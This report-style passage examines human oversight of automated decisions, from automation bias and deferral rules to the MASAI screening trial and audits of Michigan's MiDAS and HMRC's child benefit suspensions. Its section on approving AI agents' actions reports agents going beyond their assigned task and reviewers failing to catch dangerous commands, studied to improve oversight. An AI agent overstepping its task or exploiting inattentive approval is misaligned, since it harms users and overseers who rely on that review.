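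Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments give people little chance to develop such skills. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 told participants the right answers as they went along. A typical participant judged 30 cases in one session without any practice. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the human–AI combination tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.3, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31).

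None of these studies varied feedback experimentally, so feedback may not have caused the difference. Even if feedback helps, many reviewers would not get it. For example, an officer who stops a payment may never learn whether the claimant was honest.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists advice from a supposed AI, some of it deliberately wrong. With correct advice, the radiologists put about 80% of mammograms in the right category. With wrong advice, according to Margondai and colleagues, they were right only 20% to 45% of the time, and experience reduced the drop in accuracy but didn't eliminate it.

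If the most experienced radiologists worked at these rates, *c* would be 45% and *w* would be 20%. Their review would reduce errors only if the machine was wrong on more than about 30% of mammograms. For the least experienced radiologists, the machine would have to be wrong on about half. These figures overstate the danger to patients, because a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, but they show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert.

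People can also be too reluctant to accept advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a score from a fictitious AI lie detector, which for half the participants was right 89% of the time. Given one true and one false account picked at random, this detector had a 0.90 probability of ranking the false one as more deceptive. People who had seen its scores had only a 0.76 probability of doing so.

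Participants' judgments differed most from the detector's scores when those scores strongly indicated that someone was lying. The rating scale may partly explain this, because a person who ignores the detector and answers near the middle is further from its extreme scores than from its moderate ones. Loconte and colleagues also point out that people usually assume others are honest, that accusing someone of lying has social consequences, and that participants overrated their own ability to spot lies.

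Judges also often overrule a tool's recommendation to release a defendant, according to evidence from several American jurisdictions cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). They often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Detaining more people than the tool recommends is not necessarily a mistake, since a judge may consider crimes by released defendants more serious than the tool's designers did, but the racial disparity is harder to defend.

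*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether bail judges made predictions of misconduct more accurate by overruling an algorithm. When they overruled it, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges did no better than random choice. The other 10% did better. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking events.

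De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had details from the calls and could look up a family's records, so they had their own information for judging whether a score was plausible.

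### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead people to do the wrong thing or to do nothing. An officer might stop a payment because the system flagged it, even though a payslip in the file clears the claimant. Or she might miss an obvious fraud because the system did not flag it. Green describes police in London who believed a face recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it.

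Reviewers also struggle to stay alert for rare errors. If a machine is wrong in 4% of cases, a reviewer finds nothing to correct in 24 of every 25. A more accurate machine can make reviewers less alert. Margondai and colleagues cite a field experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

Telling people to check more may not help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI's answers were usually but not always right. After researching the answers online, participants became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. In another experiment, seeing arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

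Reviewers may lose the skills they need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", in which a machine takes over the routine work, so people get less practice but are still expected to handle the cases it cannot. A recent study of colonoscopies may show this loss of skill. After AI became routine at several hospitals, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. Margondai and colleagues note that this evidence is disputed, because the study covered only 19 doctors and the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection.

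Reviewers under time pressure are tempted to approve the machine's decision, especially if approving takes one click and overruling requires a written reason and a supervisor's consent. Such rules probably reduce both the overrides that correct errors and the overrides that replace right decisions with wrong ones. An office has to measure both kinds to find out whether the rules do more harm than good.

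Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose one claim in five is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 4. An officer sees an unexplained bank deposit, which is four times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. This raises the odds to even, or a 50% probability of fraud. The machine also flags the claim because of the same deposit. If the officer treats the flag as new evidence of the same strength, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%. Both assessments of the deposit were correct, but counting it twice greatly overstates the probability of fraud.

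Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists made this mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own. The radiologists also gave the prediction too little weight, and on average it did not improve their performance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when this double counting matters most. In the model, the machine's advice helps if the person and the machine mostly have different information. When they share more information, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, though a stronger one can improve them. When they share nearly all of it, it is better to let either the person or the machine decide alone.

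### Does human review excuse a bad system?

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. Agencies can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than their staff, then point to the staff as the safeguard when someone questions it. If the algorithm fails, they can blame the person who approved its decision.

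One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. If the court did not trust the score to do that, it had little reason to let judges see it.

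Some systems are so inaccurate that even excellent review leaves too many errors. Detroit's police chief said that the city's face recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, 960 of 1,000 matches would be wrong. A detective who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and kept every correct one would still have 96 wrong matches and 40 correct ones, so about 70% of the remaining suspects would be innocent.

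*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about companies and commentators who use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. It suggests asking what effect the person has on the system's decisions, and what evidence there is of that effect. Michigan's fraud system, for example, wrongly accused many people even in cases where staff were involved.

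But this criticism applies mainly to review that nobody has designed or tested. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that reviewers need to understand when to intervene and have the power to do so, along with enough time and clear responsibilities. A benefits officer has a realistic chance of catching errors if she can phone the claimant, spend twenty minutes on the file, and restore a payment without asking her manager. She also needs information the machine lacks, or a better understanding of what its information means, because otherwise she can only repeat its work.

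Green accepts that better training and design could improve oversight but doubts they could fix it completely. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned review works, and get public approval before they start. These requirements seem reasonable for any system that can take away someone's income or freedom.

An office can collect some of this evidence by mixing test cases with known answers into a reviewer's normal work, without letting the results take effect. Margondai and colleagues recommend inserting known errors to measure what share of them reviewers catch. The office should also insert correct decisions to measure what share reviewers spoil. In the example at the start of this section, the reviewer had to keep the share of correct decisions she spoiled below 1.25%. She would have to review about 240 correct decisions without spoiling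 any before the office could be 95% confident that she met this limit. If she failed, the office could look for a better way to combine her judgement with the machine's, or stop the review.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents have created a new kind of review. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug may have to approve dozens of commands before it finishes. This is likely to cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for these approvals by default until August 2026, and users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

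Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. None of these commands ran. The testers caught only 143 of them (13.6%), and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

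The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding the testers to the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have cared less about a test environment than about their own work. The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands the check blocked, not how many safe ones, though a wrongly blocked command usually does little harm because the agent can look for another way or ask the user. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

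Approval requests often leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine even if the script would delete the user's files. A command can also be harmless by itself but complete a harmful series of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing reviewers how each request relates to what the agent has already done.

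Users may still approve actions beyond an agent's task even when they can set rules in advance. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. Only 26 of their 140 rules settled a decision in advance, and the rest required the agent to ask the participant. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the agent's task and were not stopped.

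Designers should also be careful about what they infer from approvals. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than growing trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers may then train agents on these approvals. An agent could learn to treat actions people barely looked at as ones they were happy with.

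People seem to pay more attention to an agent's plans than to its individual commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a command. Some users may have rejected plans because they wanted the work done differently. But a plan is also easier to judge, because it describes the work as a whole and the user knows what they asked for. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Asking for approval less often might make people more attentive, but probably not attentive enough. Even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

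## What reduces the errors of automated decisions?

Reviewers miss many of a machine's errors, so it is usually better to prevent errors than to rely on catching them. An office can start with the information it gives the system.

### Better data and labels

Collecting more information about each case can remove errors that no change to the algorithm could, because a system cannot distinguish cases that look the same in its records. Suppose 100 claims show an unexplained bank deposit, 60 of them are fraudulent, and nothing else in the records separates them. The best possible rule flags all 100 and makes 40 errors. If the office then asks for one more document, which shows that 30 of the honest claimants and none of the fraudulent ones had received a tax refund, it can clear those 30 and flag the other 70, making only 10 errors.

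Labels are the recorded answers a system learns from. If clerks occasionally press the wrong button, the mistakes are random, and more records mostly make up for them. But if investigators used to record fraud too readily when a claimant had worked abroad, the system will learn to do the same, and more records of this kind will only reinforce the error. The office then needs new labels, which it could get by having two experts separately re-decide a sample of old cases and discuss any they disagree on.

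### Calibration

A system is calibrated if about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% turn out positive, and likewise for other scores. An office can check this by grouping past cases by score and finding the share of positives in each group. The groups need to be fairly large, because the share among 100 cases scored at 80% can be 8 percentage points off by chance.

Calibration matters because the threshold for acting is a probability. For an office that considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 91%. Suppose an overconfident system gives a score of 95% to each of 100 claims, of which only 70 are fraudulent. If a missed fraud counts as one unit of harm, stopping all the payments causes 300 units because it wrongs 30 honest people, while making all the payments would have caused 70.

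The office can fix this by replacing each score with the share of checked claims with that score that were fraudulent, so that 95% becomes 70%. This doesn't make the system any better at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones. A system that gives every claim a 2% probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated if 2% of claims are fraudulent, but it is useless for deciding which claims to check.

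One way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it the same question many times. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had a model check the same sentence for factual errors 50 times and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. This measure was fairly well calibrated. It would fail on a case that the model misreads the same way every time.

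Staff may not notice when calibration gets worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) discusses a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time. Doctors can spot an absurd prediction about one patient, but routine use had not revealed that the probabilities were off across all patients.

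### When the machine should not decide

With calibrated probabilities, an office can have the system decide only the cases on which it is likely to be right. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in the 1950s. Let *q* be the probability that the system's answer is right, *C_err* the cost of a wrong decision and *C_pass* the cost of passing the case to a person. Deciding has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C_err*, so the system should decide when this is less than *C_pass*. Rearranging gives the rule in the form that *Odds Law* (2026) uses:

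*q* > 1 − *C_pass* / *C_err*.

If a wrong decision costs £500 and a review costs £25, the system should decide only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

Suppose the system receives 10,000 claims. It is 99% likely to be right on 5,000 of them, 96% on 2,000, 90% on 1,500, 80% on 1,000 and 60% on 500. The table shows the results at different thresholds if reviewers never make mistakes.

| Lowest confidence at which the system decides | Share of claims decided | Errors | Error rate among decided claims | Cost of errors and reviews |
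|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 50 | 1.0% | £150,000 |
| 96% | 70% | 130 | 1.9% | £140,000 |
| 90% | 85% | 280 | 3.3% | £177,500 |
| 80% | 95% | 480 | 5.1% | £252,500 |
| 60% | 100% | 680 | 6.8% | £340,000 |

The cheapest option is for the system to decide the claims at 96% and above, as Chow's rule predicts. But reviewers make mistakes. If they are wrong on 8% of claims, passing a claim to a reviewer costs £25 plus 8% of £500, or £65. The threshold then falls to 87%, so the system should also decide the claims at 90%.

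*Odds Law* proves that if the score is calibrated, raising the threshold never increases the error rate among the decided cases, but if the score is uncalibrated, a stricter threshold may remove the wrong cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A claim is ambiguous if similar past claims were sometimes fraudulent and sometimes honest, and a good system will give it a middling score. A novel claim is unlike anything in the training data, for example because the claimant has a kind of income that didn't exist when the office collected its records. The system may classify such a claim with high confidence and be wrong, so the office needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases.

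### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every review as equally good. But a claim that is hard for the machine may be just as hard for an officer, and an officer may easily settle a claim about which the machine is fairly sure. Learning to defer means estimating, for each case, how likely the machine and the person each are to be right. The system should pass on a case if

*h* − *q* > *C_pass* / *C_err*,

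where *h* is the probability that the person would be right. With the same costs as before, the officer must be at least 5 percentage points more likely to be right than the machine.

Suppose the system is 90% likely to be right about a claimant's working hours, and an officer who can phone the employer is 99% likely to be right. The system should pass this claim to the officer, even though its confidence is above the 87% threshold. If a claim depends on a complicated medical history, the system might be right 75% of the time and the officer 65%. The system should then decide the claim itself, even though its confidence is below the threshold. If a 25% chance of error seems too high, the office needs more evidence about the claim or a medical expert, because the officer is more likely to be wrong than the system.

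To estimate *h*, the office needs past cases that its staff decided and for which it knows the right answer. The office can add deferral to a system it already has instead of building a new one. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that one way of doing so is equivalent to applying Chow's rule after adjusting the data to reflect what the expert is good at.

The estimates can go out of date as people gain practice or get tired. In the fact-checking study, the average accuracy of unaided people rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds. If officers have time for only 500 claims, the system should send them those with the largest gap between *h* and *q*.

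### Conformal risk control

An office that wants a guarantee that its system will rarely make a certain kind of error can use conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues described in a 2022 paper of the same name. The guarantee does not require the system's scores to be calibrated.

Suppose the system automatically refuses claims that score above a threshold, and the office wants wrong refusals to be at most 1% of all claims. It takes *n* randomly chosen claims whose right answers it knows, called the calibration cases. For each possible threshold, it counts how many valid claims the system would have refused, *k*. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

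(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.01.

With 1,000 calibration cases, *k* can be at most 9. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the system will wrongly refuse the next claim. With fewer than 99 calibration cases, no threshold satisfies the condition even if *k* is 0, and the system should not refuse anyone automatically. The method works for any error that can only become less frequent as the threshold rises.

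The guarantee limits wrong refusals as a share of all claims, not as a share of refusals. If the system refuses only 2% of claims, half of those refusals could be wrong under a 1% limit. To limit errors among the decided cases, an office needs a different bound. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes one that limits the probability that the error rate among those cases exceeds a chosen level.

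The 1% guarantee is also an average over everybody, so the system could still wrongly refuse far more than 1% of a small group, such as people who have worked abroad. The office can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but it needs at least 99 cases from each group to guarantee the 1% rate.

Finally, the method assumes that new claims resemble the calibration cases. More precisely, it assumes that the new claim and the calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A recession or a change in the benefit rules can make this assumption false, and the formula does not detect when that happens.

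### Keeping the judgements separate

When a person decides a case, the office has to choose whether to show her the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the hybrid confirmation tree, an alternative to showing the AI's answer as advice. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

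The researchers used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The tree was more accurate than AI advice on all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. People who received advice mostly kept their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time, while a tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains were larger than the losses.

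The tree needed a tiebreaker in about a third of cases. Over 10,000 cases, it would add about 3,300 human judgements and prevent 445 errors, or roughly seven extra judgements for each error prevented. Saving the best people for breaking ties helps. Compared with using AI advice, the weakest third of decision-makers were 17 points more accurate when one of the strongest third broke the tie, but about one point less accurate when another of the weakest third did.

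This was a calculation from existing answers, not a live trial, and real tiebreakers might behave differently if they knew that the first two judgements conflicted. It also doesn't follow that the tree beats the AI alone. In effect, the tree takes a majority vote between two people and a machine. If *p* is the probability that each person is right, *a* is the probability that the machine is right, and their errors are independent, the vote beats the machine only if

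(*p* / (1 − *p*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*).

People who are right 75% of the time therefore improve a machine's decisions only if the machine is right less than 90% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the office should have left the people out.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind also kept the judgements separate, but used people's answers only where the AI was unsure. The AI and the people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Using the people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold partly because it worked well on these same sentences, so the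 gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its conclusion. When they saw its conclusion along with its reasoning or its confidence, they followed it too often when it was wrong. In the last round, when people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything made them less accurate than working alone.

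In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove when combining a person's answers with a machine's is more accurate than using either alone. If any answer the two agree on stands, this happens if and only if more than half of the person's overrides are right (the usual test for review) and the machine is right in more than half of the cases where its answer replaces the person's.

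Humans and AI together did better than either alone in only three of seven sets of clinical data. In one of the other four, radiologists judged knee scans and then saw advice from a simulated AI. They overruled the AI 440 times, but it had been right in 238 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

Campagner and colleagues' figures suggest that clinicians in the four failures corrected the AI too often, as Berger and colleagues also found. The clinicians kept their own answer about 85% to 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but accepted the AI's answer only 16% to 41% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. Campagner and colleagues explain the failures differently, as a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

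### Routing mammograms by risk

The best test of routing cases by score is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were about 7% of the total.

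*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
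|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. These results are strong evidence that a screening programme can safely stop giving every mammogram two readers, at least under similar conditions.

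The evidence that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers is weaker than some reports suggest. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer of them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the study did not show a reduction. It was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it did.

Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, including interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of cancers. The extra diagnoses therefore probably include cancers that ordinary screening would have found later, which is a benefit, and perhaps some harmless ones that patients would have been better off not knowing about. The AI group had no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, but the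 largest increase in invasive cancers was in the lowest grade. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

The trial also doesn't show how much of the effect came from routing and how much from the scores and marks, which the radiologists could see. Routing alone reduces the number of readings, so the extra detections probably came mostly from the scores and marks. Radiologists still decided which of the AI's warnings to act on, and called back only 39% of the women it placed in roughly the top 1% of risk.

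Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the MASAI trial tested one AI system in one country with fairly experienced radiologists. England launched a trial with nearly 700,000 women in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A software update can change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%.

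In MASAI, at least one person still read every mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that used past scans to examine what would have happened if radiologists had read only those the AI rated as high risk. This could have cut their reading by about 70%, but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the radiologists would do with the time saved.

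### Making reviewers think first

In MASAI, radiologists were supposed to finish reading a mammogram before turning on the AI's marks. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these measures than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But they disliked the most effective designs the most.

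Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the clinicians decided before seeing the advice, which may be one reason they rejected so much good advice. None of those studies compared this order with another, so this explanation is uncertain.

Suppose the extra step takes an officer two minutes per claim and the officer costs £30 an hour. The step then costs £1 per claim. If a wrong decision costs £500, the step pays for itself if it prevents at least one error in every 500 claims. An office could therefore require it only for claims where errors are common or especially harmful.

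Reviewers seem to prefer concentrating on some of the cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked at borderline marks or at the kinds of answer the AI marked badly.

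*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The researchers added a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a way to share conversations with other tutors. Both made the work more satisfying, though the study did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors. The tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered. The course had used their feedback to update the assistant only once, a problem that changes to the interface could not fix.

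## How are systems in use audited, and what have audits found?

A system may make far more errors on real claims than expected, even if the office using it has collected good data, set its threshold carefully and given its reviewers enough time. An audit is a systematic check of a system's decisions against a stated standard. A thorough auditor counts the errors, finds out why they happened, and checks that the office has corrected them.

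### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor examines a benefits office's fraud system. A full audit would have eight steps:

1. Fix the standard. The auditor decides what counts as an error before looking at any cases. If a claimant received too much money by accident, calling her overpaid is correct but calling her a fraudster is not.
2. Get access to the case files, the system's outputs and, if possible, the system itself.
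3. Draw cases at random, both from the claims the system flagged and from those it cleared.
4. Have experts re-decide the cases without seeing the system's answers.
5. Compare the error rates of different groups, such as men and women.
6. Trace the causes. A hundred errors may come from one line of code.
7. Repair past harm. The office looks for everyone the same fault affected, including people who never complained.
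8. Test again, since a repair can fail or cause new errors.

Few audits include all eight steps. The last is easy to neglect because the public has usually lost interest by then. City & State New York (2026) reported that a follow-up to a 2023 audit of New York City's use of AI found that the city had carried out only part of the auditors' advice.

### Who audits, and what they can see

An organisation's own auditors know its systems and can get files quickly, but they work for the same bosses as the people they check. A contracted firm may have skills that a small office lacks, but it has a reason to be lenient because the client chooses it, pays it and can replace it the next year. A public auditor doesn't depend on the organisation for money and often has the legal power to demand records. Journalists and academics are also independent, but they have to rely on what the organisation publishes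 or is legally required to release.

Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for their risk of fraud and investigated those with the highest scores. *rotterdam risk score* describes how journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED used freedom of information laws to get the system's code, training data and model. An auditor who has the model can change one fact about a person and see whether the score changes. The journalists found that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

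An auditor without access to a system can test it from outside, for example by sending an employer pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the employer invites applicants with one group of names to interview much more often, something in the process is treating the names differently. But the auditor can't tell whether the software or a recruiter is responsible, and so can't say what needs to be fixed.

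### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the MiDAS system to identify fraud and impose penalties, often without a person reviewing the case. State law sets large penalties for fraud, and the agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million, according to Huq's article in Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed these cases itself. Associated Press (2017) reported the first results in January 2017, and the agency published the final results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

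| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone (first results) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer alone (final results) | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator (final results) | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

The 93% figure covers only the first cases reviewed, though people still quote it, and the agency's director repeated it in a letter about replacing the system (Dale, 2023). For the computer's findings as a whole, 85% is the better figure. If the first cases are part of the final count, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest. The first batch may have been unusually weak, or the reviewers may have become stricter.

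The cases that investigators handled probably differed from the start, so the investigators' work may not account for the whole halving of the error rate. If both sets had begun with 15 real frauds in every 100 flags, investigators would have had to clear about 86% of the false flags, without clearing any real frauds, to end up with 44% of findings wrong. Few reviewers in experiments have done anywhere near that well. In any case, the agency could not defend nearly half of the findings that a person had worked on.

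An earlier announcement, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gave the causes of reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged claimants' wages over a quarter, so they could appear to have earned money in weeks when they had no work, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Even a careful investigator would have repeated the computer's error if she worked from the same averages.

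Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which were often hard to get. A reversal therefore meant that the agency could not prove fraud, but it did not establish that the claimant was innocent. The agency also said that in most reversals across the whole review, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Checking only for overpayments would have produced a much lower error rate. But intent was the right standard, because the state had accused these people of fraud and penalised them for it.

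The agency stopped letting the computer make fraud findings in August 2015. In August 2017, almost four years after MiDAS started, it was still paying out more than $20.8 million in refunds. The review covered only people the agency had penalised, so it does not show how many frauds MiDAS missed.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. In 2024, it piloted the use of Home Office travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad, and in August 2025 it began doing this on a much larger scale. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people in the larger exercise and asked them to prove that they still lived in the UK. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported in a letter to Parliament that the claimants were eligible in about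 14,400 of the 23,700 cases closed by late July 2026, or 61%. In Northern Ireland, they were eligible in 744 of 826 cases, or 90%.

HMRC says that its staff decided to suspend each payment, so these were not automated decisions in the strict sense. But apart from a few early checks, staff suspended the payment as soon as they opened an enquiry, before hearing from the claimant, so in practice the travel data determined the decision.

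The public spending watchdog investigated what had gone wrong. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the pilot had worked better, and several of the problems came from changes HMRC made afterwards or from faults in the data:

- In the pilot, staff first checked payroll records and removed people who still had a job in the UK. HMRC dropped this check because experienced staff were not available and it was too complicated for temporary ones. When it brought back a simpler version in the autumn, it restored 5,327 payments.
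- The travel records showed who had booked to fly, including people who then cancelled, and they covered only flights. Someone who flew out of Belfast and came home by road from Dublin appeared never to have returned.
- The search covered absences over the past five years instead of the past 12 months. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and HMRC noticed it only after the launch.

The pilot should have been a warning too, because 39% of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. HMRC considered the pilot a success because its other child benefit checks were wrong about half the time and it expected to save about £14 for every £1 it spent. But those figures measure only money saved and ineligible claimants caught, not the effect on eligible families who suddenly lose income.

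HMRC had no direct measure of how claimants were coping, and complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise. HMRC realised something was wrong when more and more claimants phoned, and the press noticed at about the same time. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes reports from hundreds of households in Northern Ireland and then from families across Britain.

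HMRC's internal auditors finished in December 2025, six months before the independent National Audit Office published its report. They found that no senior official was in charge and that working-level staff had dropped the payroll check without a formal risk assessment. The National Audit Office mainly put the failures on the public record, with figures that Parliament could use. It did not re-decide any claims, so its error rates rely on HMRC's decisions. From late October, HMRC let people confirm by phone that they were eligible, without documents, so a few of the 14,400 may not have been eligible.

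HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to a total of 51 people. It restarted the checks in March 2026 with the payroll check back in place. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, so an eligible family flagged by a false match usually has to do some paperwork but doesn't lose its payments.

Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed since the restart were ineligible, compared with 39% before it. The final share could be quite different, because HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and tends to clear eligible people faster. In the first round, ineligible claimants made up 8% of closed cases in November but 41% by February.

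### New York City's hiring audits

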